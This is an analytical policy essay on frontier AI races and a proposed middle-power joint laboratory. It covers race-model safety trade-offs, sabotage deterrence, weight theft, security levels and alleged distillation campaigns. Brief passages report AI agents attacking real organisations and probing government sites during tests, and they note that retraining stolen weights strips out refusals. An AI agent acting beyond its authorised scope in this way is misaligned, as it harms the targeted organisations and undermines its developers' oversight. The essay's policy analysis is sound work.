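Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader has chosen safety s, and a rival trails it by Δ. To win, the rival must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning like this is worth about s − Δ to the rival, because that is the probability that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival will therefore undercut the leader if

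s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can prevent this by setting its safety level at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. It has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning and a lower level would make its AI more likely to fail. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

### Adding an entrant

If the leader has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.7, and e = 1 for every team, the gap is 0.2, so the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. These invented numbers serve as a baseline for seeing how the risk changes when a third team enters.

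An entrant at 0.4 changes nothing, because it would undercut the leader only if the leader's safety rose above 0.5, and the team at 0.7 has already forced the leader's safety down to 0.2. An entrant at 0.85 cuts the leader's safety to 0.05.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention different levels only as a possible refinement. If enmity varies, each rival limits the leader's safety to its distance from the leader divided by its own enmity, and the lowest limit applies. If the entrant at 0.85 has an enmity of only 0.25, its limit is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, the same as the existing rival's, so the leader's safety does not change.

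| Teams behind a leader at 0.9 | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Rival at 0.7 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The same rival and a hostile entrant at 0.4 (e = 1) | 0.2 | 80% |
| The same rival and a hostile entrant at 0.85 (e = 1) | 0.05 | 95% |
| The same rival and a cooler entrant at 0.85 (e = 0.5) | 0.1 | 90% |
| The same rival and a friendly entrant at 0.85 (e = 0.25) | 0.2 | 80% |

So closeness to the leader and hostility towards it matter more than the number of teams. This complicates the case for pooling. Suppose three middle powers could each reach 0.4 alone. As separate entrants, they would leave the leader's safety at 0.2. If they combined their chips and staff and reached 0.85, they would cut it to 0.05 unless they were on fairly good terms with the leader. If all three were already near 0.85, merging would hardly matter, because only the closest rival limits the leader's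 safety.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. In this example, the entrant would need to merge with the leader to improve safety. If the entrant at 0.85 joined the leader, safety would return to 0.2, and if the combined team reached 1.0, safety would rise to 0.3. This is an argument for becoming a junior partner in an American project, which would mean depending on Washington.

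A bloc's enmity depends on who is ahead. Most European governments would presumably rather see an American company win than a Chinese one, so their enmity might be low now and much higher if a Chinese company took the lead. Events can also change it. If the cut-off of June 2026 raised European enmity towards an American leader from 0.25 to 0.5, the entrant at 0.85 would halve the leader's safety. The cut-off did more than any other episode to strengthen the case for a European laboratory, but it may also have made such a laboratory more dangerous.

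A team's friendliness helps only while that team is behind. If the entrant reached a capability of 0.95, the old leader would trail it by 0.05 with an enmity of 1, so the entrant would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to stay ahead.

The leading American developers already seem close to one another. On UK AISI's expert hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored less than three percentage points apart. If that gap is typical, a laboratory a year behind them would add little to the pressure they already put on each other.

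### When more teams mean more risk, and when they don't

Nobody knows in advance how capable an entrant will be, so Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from the range between 0 and µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than skimping on precautions. If capabilities are public and µ is no greater than e, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). With µ and e both at 1, that is 67 per cent for two teams, 75 per cent for three and 83 per cent for five. Extra teams raise the risk here because one of them is more likely to be just behind the leader.

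On these figures, adding three separate entrants to a two-team race would be worse than adding one pooled entrant (83 per cent against 75). But the comparison treats the pooled entrant as no more capable than any of its members, and governments would pool their resources to become more capable.

Extra teams can also lower the risk. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in this setting, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With µ = 1, the extra teams raise the risk as usual, from 56 to 72 per cent.

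In a third setting, teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger here too, but their formula gives zero risk when µ is at least e × n. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, ten teams could race with full precautions. Frontier AI is probably closest to the first setting, since companies advertise their test results, although they can hide what their unreleased models can do.

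### Luck, bluffing and accidents

The harshest assumption in the model is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a contest between two states in which luck matters. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With m = 5, a state whose score is 0.05 lower still wins 44 per cent of the time, and one whose score is 0.5 lower wins 8 per cent of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, so the earlier result is a special case. As m falls towards zero, cutting corners gains a state almost nothing, and both stay fully safe.

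Decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous. The commercial AI race doesn't look very decisive now, since customers can switch models and, according to Leicht, a lead soon fades. That would change if a leader could use its AI to speed up its own research and stay ahead permanently. A close entrant would then be much more dangerous than it is now.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are risky as well, both states take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own caution. Even the entrant at 0.4 could then do harm. This version seems more realistic after the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations during tests.

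The danger also depends on what competitors believe about each other. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American build-up partly on this false belief. A European laboratory that exaggerated its progress to secure funding might provoke a similar reaction from the United States or China.

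Catching up can sometimes make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that choose between deploying a risky technology at once and waiting until they understand it better. A state that is behind and either weak or only moderately hostile waits unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile one deploys early, and the shared risk falls if it catches up, presumably because it can then compete without taking that gamble. The worst position would be a bloc that is on bad terms with the leader and has paid for a laboratory good enough to have a chance of winning, but not to compete safely.

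*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental support for this worry. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

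Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and tended to play unsafe more when they were behind. The first two tests were planned, but the last two relationships were found afterwards and need a fresh test. The effect of falling behind was also statistically fragile. The study is a small piece of evidence, and in its game a disaster hurt only the player who caused it.

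### Three equal laboratories compared with two

The economist Li Gan puts more weight on the number of competitors. In Gan's model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI models more capable. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all of them.

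A laboratory deciding whether to wait another month weighs the danger it would avoid against the profit and the chance of the prize it would lose. With more competitors, more of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on others, so the laboratory counts a smaller share of the danger. It also has more rivals from whom it could take the prize. Both effects push it to go faster. Each laboratory accepts a month's delay only if that sufficiently cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added up). The required cut is 5.0 percentage points with two laboratories, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. If they all had to follow a common rule, 0.25 points would be enough.

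In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three laboratories would race at full speed. The percentages are therefore illustrative, and the only finding to take from them is that risk rises with the number of laboratories.

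The laboratories in the model are also identical, so the third has as much computing power as each of the first two. In reality, the middle powers have far less than the United States. Gan's result is a good reason to worry about a middle-power project on the scale of Leicht's $500 billion plan, but it hardly applies to EFAI, the small European laboratory.

Gan also shows that a responsible newcomer could achieve little by its own restraint. If one of three laboratories almost stopped its capability research, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

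Extra competitors add no pressure in one special case, where every laboratory publishes all its capability findings at once, because nobody could then get ahead by hurrying. EFAI advertises open science, but it couldn't bring this about by publishing its own findings while the American companies kept theirs secret. Gan doesn't discuss what foreign rivals would do with the published findings.

### Threats of sabotage

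States may act before anyone wins the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions two proposals, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026), in which the United States and China deter each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. The argument is that neither side has much reason to rush for a decisive lead if it expects to be attacked as soon as it gets close to one. A middle-power laboratory that approached the frontier would presumably become a target too.

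In the race model, sabotage seems able to make the race either safer or more dangerous. Setting the hostile entrant back from 0.85 to 0.4 would return the leader's safety from 0.05 to 0.2. But an attack would also make enemies. Suppose the entrant was friendly (e = 0.25), and an attack pushed it back only to 0.8 while raising its enmity to 1. The limit it places on the leader's safety would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, making the race more dangerous even though the attack succeeded.

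The threat also depends on knowing when a project has advanced far enough to justify an attack. This is hard to judge because capability grows gradually and developers can keep their strongest models private. A government that expects an attack has good reason to hide its progress, spread its computers over several countries, or hurry to finish before anyone notices. An attacker that misjudges a project may bomb a data centre that hospitals rely on because of a model that was never dangerous.

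Sabotage could also escalate, and this risk differs among middle powers. An attack on a site in France or Britain would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Germany, Canada and Japan have no nuclear weapons of their own and rely on the United States for protection, which would be a problem if the saboteur was American. But the United States would have little need to sabotage an ally while it controlled the supply of chips, so the more serious threat would come from China or Russia.

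Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more open to deterrence. They argue that racing would increase the danger of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They prefer cooperation, "perhaps" with carefully designed deterrence. That position is reasonable for two nuclear powers with secure lines of communication, but it is a weaker basis for the security of a laboratory owned by seven European states, because they would have to agree on how to respond to an attack.

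A milder threat may also deter racing to some extent. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms may hold back now because each expects that if it speeds up, the other will return to full speed. Each firm can carry out this punishment alone, without attacking anyone.

### The pauses of 2026

Two developers slowed down in the summer of 2026, although simple race models suggest that no developer will do so unless its rivals do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused for two weeks reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI stopped training its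 latest models until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race models, because neither company made its pause depend on the other's. But both companies were responding to accidents involving their own agents, for which they could expect to be blamed, while the race models are mainly about dangers that would harm everyone. The pauses were also short. OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

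On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for developers to pace the frontier, or slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day. A company can want a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone, so the releases were not necessarily hypocritical, but they are what the race models would predict without an agreement.

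Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They voluntarily promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan finds that it would not slow the race in the model, because each laboratory would gain as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still reduce the risk by making the companies spend more on safety, but the laboratories in the model respond by racing somewhat faster.

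Fudenberg and Koh give the most hopeful account of when firms would slow down without being forced. In their model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and it grows as the gap widens. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leader eventually pauses, and the follower catches up and then pauses too. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

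Hidden progress makes this kind of restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which uses a related model, reaches a similar conclusion. When the danger is high, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and if they can't observe each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that information usually makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose once and can't react, while these firms can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. Developers release new AI models every few months, so the assumption that firms can react is probably more realistic until the last stage of a decisive race.

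### Whether a further bloc would help or hinder a slowdown

If a slowdown needs everyone's consent, a third party can't make agreement more likely just by being willing to sign. It has to make the other two more willing to slow down, and it may prefer not to slow down itself. A bloc that is behind gains most if the leaders pause while it continues. The leaders might tolerate this from a distant follower, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger comes from whoever is in front, but they would be less tolerant of a bloc that was about to overtake them.

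A freeze that applied to everyone would be harder for the bloc to accept, because it would keep the bloc in second place permanently. Some critics of pacing already warn that government intervention would mainly protect the established companies. European leaders would have a stronger reason to say so if they had just spent tens of billions of euros on a laboratory.

Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI strategy presented the Commission on 30 November with a plan for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. The plan is about AI in industry, so the 12-18 month deadline may have little to do with frontier models. Still, a government that believes it has so little time is unlikely to volunteer for a pause, though it might well welcome a pause by developers in California. In Gan's main scenario,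 a joint delay of up to 12 months would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. It would also give Europe most of the time the envoy says it needs.

Some evidence points the other way. The Commission and three of EFAI's seven founding states (Finland, Germany and the Netherlands) signed the Call for Control in September. So supporters of a laboratory can also endorse limits on paper, at least while the laboratory is too small for the limits to affect it.

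Covi Franklin (2026), in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is optimistic that middle powers can act as go-betweens. Franklin argues that the rift between Europe and Washington makes European governments more credible in Beijing, which used to see them as part of the American camp. They could work with China on incident response and on warning signs that should trigger a change of course. If China accepted some limits, American safety advocates could argue that caution needn't mean losing. Franklin admits that much of this rests on hope, and moving from an incident hotline to a limit on training would take a lot of diplomacy.

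None of this requires a frontier laboratory, and owning one would probably make a European proposal to slow down look self-serving. Testing would be more useful to a go-between than a laboratory, since it makes progress harder to hide. A laboratory might still give its owners a place at talks that would otherwise include only the two great powers, which is an advantage if they use it to argue for limits.

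Middle powers could also agree to stay out of the race in exchange for shared technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which a lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because both sides do better by keeping it. If leadership is very valuable, though, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two states. In AI, a European bloc might give up training a frontier model in return for guaranteed access to American ones. After the June cut-off, it would want more than a promise, and it could bargain better if Washington believed it was able to build the model.

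### A race to the top

Supporters of a responsible entrant think competition could also improve safety. Many skilled researchers care how their employer handles dangerous models. If a new laboratory offered good work and strict safeguards, some would move there, and the older companies would have to tighten their own safeguards to keep the rest. Abecassis and colleagues list safety as one of the things that would attract talent to a joint laboratory.

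Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of this idea. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely to put more emphasis on safety. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). So one developer's commitment can lead a rival to at least promise to match it. But Altman was responding to a direct competitor at the frontier while both companies were under heavy public pressure, and nothing suggests that he made the promise to keep his staff. Anthropic's arrival also gave OpenAI one more close rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing takes time and resources away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which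 makes it harder for researchers to compare employers.

There is even less evidence about recruitment. Thirty researchers signed a statement backing the planned European laboratory that probably became EFAI, but that doesn't show they would move to Paris to work there. Leicht's plan to match American pay suggests he doesn't think good intentions would be enough to recruit researchers.

Hiring researchers from the leader could make the race more dangerous. If an entrant hired enough of them to reduce the leader's capability from 0.9 to 0.85, the rival at 0.7 would be only 0.15 behind, and the leader's safety would fall from 0.2 to 0.15, even if the entrant's own capability never exceeded 0.4. An entrant could avoid this by hiring from universities or, like LawZero, by having its staff work on safety methods that other developers could adopt.

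## How theft and leaks spread capability

Even a joint laboratory too slow to affect the race could spread dangerous capability if outsiders obtained what it had built. They could steal its models' weights or learn its training methods. They could also copy some of a model's behaviour by distillation, which means training a weaker model on its outputs.

### Weights, methods and copied behaviour

Stolen weights are useful almost immediately. The recipient needs only enough chips to run the model and a few people who can set it up, which is far less than training it took. Safeguards offer little protection because the filters and account checks stay on the developer's servers, and the recipient can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The result is much the same as if the developer had published the weights.

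A stolen model stays dangerous for longer than it stays commercially valuable. Customers soon move on to better models, but a model that can break into a hospital's network can keep doing so until the hospital improves its defences.

Methods are harder to guard than weights because they don't sit in one file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they exist in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. But a recipient needs chips, data and skilled staff to use them. A criminal gang could do very little with a better training method, while a company already close to the frontier might save months. Methods lose value when other developers discover them independently or find something better. Until then, a good one can improve every model its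 new owner trains, so it may stay useful longer than any single set of stolen weights.

Distillation requires a fairly good model, chips to train it further, and enough access to a stronger model to collect a great many answers. It copies only what appears in those answers. If the stronger model refuses to help with biological weapons, the copier gets no examples of such help, but general programming skill does carry over, and hacking depends on it. The copier also has to collect new answers whenever the stronger model improves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that within 24 hours of the company releasing a new model, the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model.

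### Why a multinational project has more to guard

The number of places that hold a joint laboratory's secrets would depend partly on politics. In the Oxford-led blueprint, licensing the model to members could put a copy of the weights in every member country. Leicht expects to add host countries to his project because some treasuries will want the investment at home and some governments will want a secure domestic data centre for national-security exercises. The project would at first use government and rented computers, whose operators would be further outsiders to vet. His hardware cost estimate covers "somewhat secure datacenters", a modest standard given that several intelligence services would want to steal from the project.

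He also suggests that the project could run American coding agents on its own computers. That would probably mean keeping an American company's model weights in the coalition's data centres, so the model could leak from a poorly secured site in one member state.

Each member of the project would presumably vet its own staff under its own laws. If members accepted one another's clearances, vetting for the whole project would be only as strict as that of the least strict member. Contractors need vetting too. In the 1970s, a European uranium-enrichment consortium lost its centrifuge designs through a subcontractor's employee.

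Governments would also have a claim to information. If the 27 EU states, Canada and Australia each gave their "czar" in Leicht's plan a team of ten, 290 people who didn't work for the laboratory would know a good deal about it. Some would need that knowledge to do their jobs, and their governments might feel entitled to pass it on to an ally or an arms manufacturer. The other members might consider this a leak, though the government responsible wouldn't.

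### Three sites or twelve

If each site has a chance p of a compromise in a given year, and the sites are independent, the chance that at least one of n sites suffers a compromise is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each site has a 2 per cent chance of a theft or leak each year. The chance of at least one in a year is then 5.9 per cent with three sites and 21.5 per cent with twelve. Over five years, these rise to 26 and 70 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out several factors that could change the comparison.

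Security depends partly on money. Members who shared the cost of security could protect each site better than any of them could alone. For twelve sites to be as safe overall as three, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.5 per cent instead of 2. If the members spread a three-site security budget over twelve sites, and a quarter of the money meant four times the risk, each site's yearly risk would rise to 8 per cent.

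| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a compromise |
|---|---|
| Three sites at 2% | 5.9% |
| Twelve sites at 2% | 21.5% |
| Twelve better-funded sites at 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Twelve sites sharing the budget for three, at 8% | 63% |
| Eleven sites at 1% and one at 10%, with one attempt on the weakest | 10% |

The formula also doesn't account for what would exist without the joint laboratory. If six countries would otherwise build two sites each, replacing their twelve sites with three shared ones cuts the risk of theft from 21.5 to 5.9 per cent. A thief would get a better model, though, because the shared sites would hold the best work of all six countries. If most of the six would otherwise have bought access to an American model, the joint laboratory's sites would all be additional targets.

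The last row of the table shows the effect of letting an attacker choose the site. The average risk per site is only 1.75 per cent, less than in the first row, but a competent intelligence service would target the site with a 10 per cent risk. Closing five of the better-protected sites wouldn't help. An extra site is dangerous mainly because it might be the weakest, so a common security standard with inspections could reduce risk more than limiting the number of sites.

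Real sites are also not independent, since they often share software and suppliers. If thefts happened only when a shared supplier failed and exposed all twelve sites at once, the yearly chance of a theft would be just 2 per cent, but the thief would get everything the sites held.

### The five security levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights has five levels. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and recommended defences for every level. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 should hold against organised cybercriminals and malicious insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. RAND's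 2026 report applies the same approach to methods and identifies 44 ways of losing them.

Developers don't publish their levels on this scale, according to the FAR.AI talk, so outsiders can't rank them with much confidence. There are reasons to doubt that any of them had reached level 5 in 2026. The speaker says some researchers still kept model weights on their own laptops, though developers would probably confine the weights to data centres in future. The first revision of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

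Developers have good reason not to disclose their security level, since admitting to level 2 would invite attacks. The members of a joint laboratory would still need to know each site's level, and should probably treat the lowest as the level of the whole laboratory. Securing the laboratory would be unusually hard, because the most capable attackers might include US intelligence agencies, and US companies would supply the chips.

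### The case of Linwei Ding

In the best-documented theft, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers for about a year from May 2022. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists files on Google's own chips, its networking equipment, and the software that lets thousands of chips work as one machine, but no model weights.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the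 State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding had founded a company in China, and one of its documents said it only had to replicate and upgrade Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. That would have taken far more than the files, including a manufacturer for the chips. His lawyers argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the material. They also argued that a great many Google employees and contractors could see most of it, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected the defence, but the point about access should worry anyone designing a joint laboratory. In August, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to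 Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, although it had gone on for about a year.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

The distillation cases are much larger but much less certain. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity against their models that month, according to Just Security. Anthropic later told American lawmakers, in a letter described by Lawfare, that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), made bigger claims, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists by company.

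| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused, number not given by Infobae |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million, June and July |

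The Alibaba figures from the letter and the September report overlap in time, so it would be wrong to add them together.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is decent evidence of who was asking the questions, but weaker evidence of how much the answers improved anyone's model, which only the accused companies could show. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports export controls on chips and cites distillation as a reason for them.

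The NSA, CISA and FBI have backed the companies. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of six Chinese firms' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. The advisory is an assessment by officials, and at least one part of it can't be quite right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by the agencies' own account R1 had come out early that year.

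The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out in June, and British and American testers were examining K3 in July. If the allegation is true, some of a frontier model's ability can reach a competitor within weeks.

On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot had earlier denied building its models this way. Later reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek had copied GPT-6 Astra rest largely on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes them as unverified. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

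Because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, all the campaigns it describes would count as unauthorised access, though mostly to models that customers elsewhere could buy. Its September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Since Fable was on general sale, this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone gained access to Mythos, which was restricted. Zhipu reportedly tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, found the model's defences too strong and went back to an older model. This is modest evidence that safeguards can slow the spread of a dangerous skill. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because distillation doesn't copy filters or account checks.

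In one ten-day operation, Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts located mainly in Singapore and Japan. Neither government necessarily knew, but a middle-power laboratory serving customers in a dozen member states would have to police accounts in all of them. Anthropic also says early evidence shows that new defences cut the data copyists could harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, and the sources behind the Astra reports say the copyists then turned to OpenAI. Stronger defences at one developer can therefore push copyists towards less protected ones, and a new laboratory with looser checks might become the easiest to copy from.

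Nearly all of these cases involve American companies, which have had the most worth taking. They show that well-funded developers leak, but not whether a laboratory in Paris or Montreal would leak more.

### Hiring as a legal channel

A joint laboratory would depend on secrets leaving American companies. Leicht wants most of its technical staff to be former employees of frontier developers, and he calls hiring them "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". Researchers already move between the American companies and take their working habits and half-secret techniques with them, so no company keeps a discovery to itself for long. A new laboratory that hired enough of these researchers would start with some of this knowledge.

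A researcher who changes jobs with only what she remembers is on much safer legal ground than Ding, who took files, although confidentiality agreements may still bind her. The two cases differ less in how much they spread capability, because some of the most valuable methods can be explained in a short conversation.

Leicht thinks this channel may soon close. Companies are dividing their research into separate teams that know less about each other's work, and AI agents are taking over tasks that used to require people to exchange information. The US government could close it sooner. The June order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which suggests that American officials may come to treat a French or Canadian researcher's knowledge as something to control.

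The danger of the hiring would depend on what the recruits know. Methods that already circulate among four or five American companies would spread only slightly further, and the recruits would also bring knowledge of safeguards and testing, which ought to spread. The worry is that a laboratory with 3,000 technical staff in several countries would train many people who had never worked at the frontier, and they could leave too. Its owners would have little standing to object if others hired them, having recruited staff the same way.

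Tight security at American companies would keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it would also leave middle powers more dependent on the United States, so they have reason for mixed feelings about leaks. Winter-Levy and his colleagues describe a future in which developers prevent distillation and protect their methods. In that future, the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives grows, and the United States has the means and the incentive to restrict access.

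### What the defences would cost the members

Security is another reason to prefer a few core research sites, as the blueprint does. With fewer sites, the members can afford to guard each site better and are less likely to include a poorly protected one. However, a member that hosts no machines has none to switch off. Spreading the chips over several countries, as MacAskill proposes, would give more members that option but also give a thief more places to try. The members could reduce this conflict between shared control and security by putting chips in several countries while keeping complete, usable copies of the weights in only two or three.

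Giving each employee access only to what their job requires would limit how much an insider like Ding could steal. But an engineer who knew about only one part of a training run might not realise that the whole was dangerous. A small inspection team with access to everything would solve much of this problem, though foreign intelligence services would then focus on its members, so they would need the strictest vetting.

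Members could also use the model through the laboratory's servers without holding the weights. This is the best protection against a careless or disloyal member, but it doesn't prevent distillation, and it leaves everyone dependent on the host, much as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June. It also makes independent testing harder, because some tests require changing the model or examining its internal workings, which remote users usually can't do.

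Defenses against copying could distort even ordinary tests. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and a government tester measuring hacking skill might send such prompts. The American agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copyists, so a tester mistaken for a copyist would get misleading results and might never find out. The laboratory could exempt registered testers, but they would have to trust it to do so. Inspectors working inside the hosting site, on machines that held the weights but allowed no copying, could check the answers for themselves. Their governments would still lose access to the model if they fell out with the host.

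## Open release and safeguards among developers outside the United States and China

Protecting weights from theft makes sense only if a developer intends to keep them private, and many middle-power developers publish theirs. The most important recent case is Mistral Large 4, a French model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Anyone with suitable hardware has been able to download, retrain and run it since 29 October 2026, so stealing the weights would give a thief no additional access.

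### Why they publish

Many customers want a model that nobody can take away. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, says "business continuity" is the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The June cut-off gave them a concrete reason to worry. Others want to keep their data at home. heise online's *Mistral AI* describes an earlier model, Medium 3.5, as meant mainly for customers who care more about European data sovereignty, low prices and running the model themselves than about the highest test scores.

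Mistral also has little computing power. It trained Large 4 on a French cluster that draws 10 megawatts, while the data centres in Leicht's $500 billion plan would draw at least 500 times as much. Mistral would struggle to serve the whole world from its own machines, and it has to buy fewer chips when customers run the model on their own.

Chinese competition also encourages open release. Businesses can already download good Chinese models, so a middle-power developer would find it hard to sell a closed model that was no better. In August, Mistral began offering its customers a Chinese model, GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

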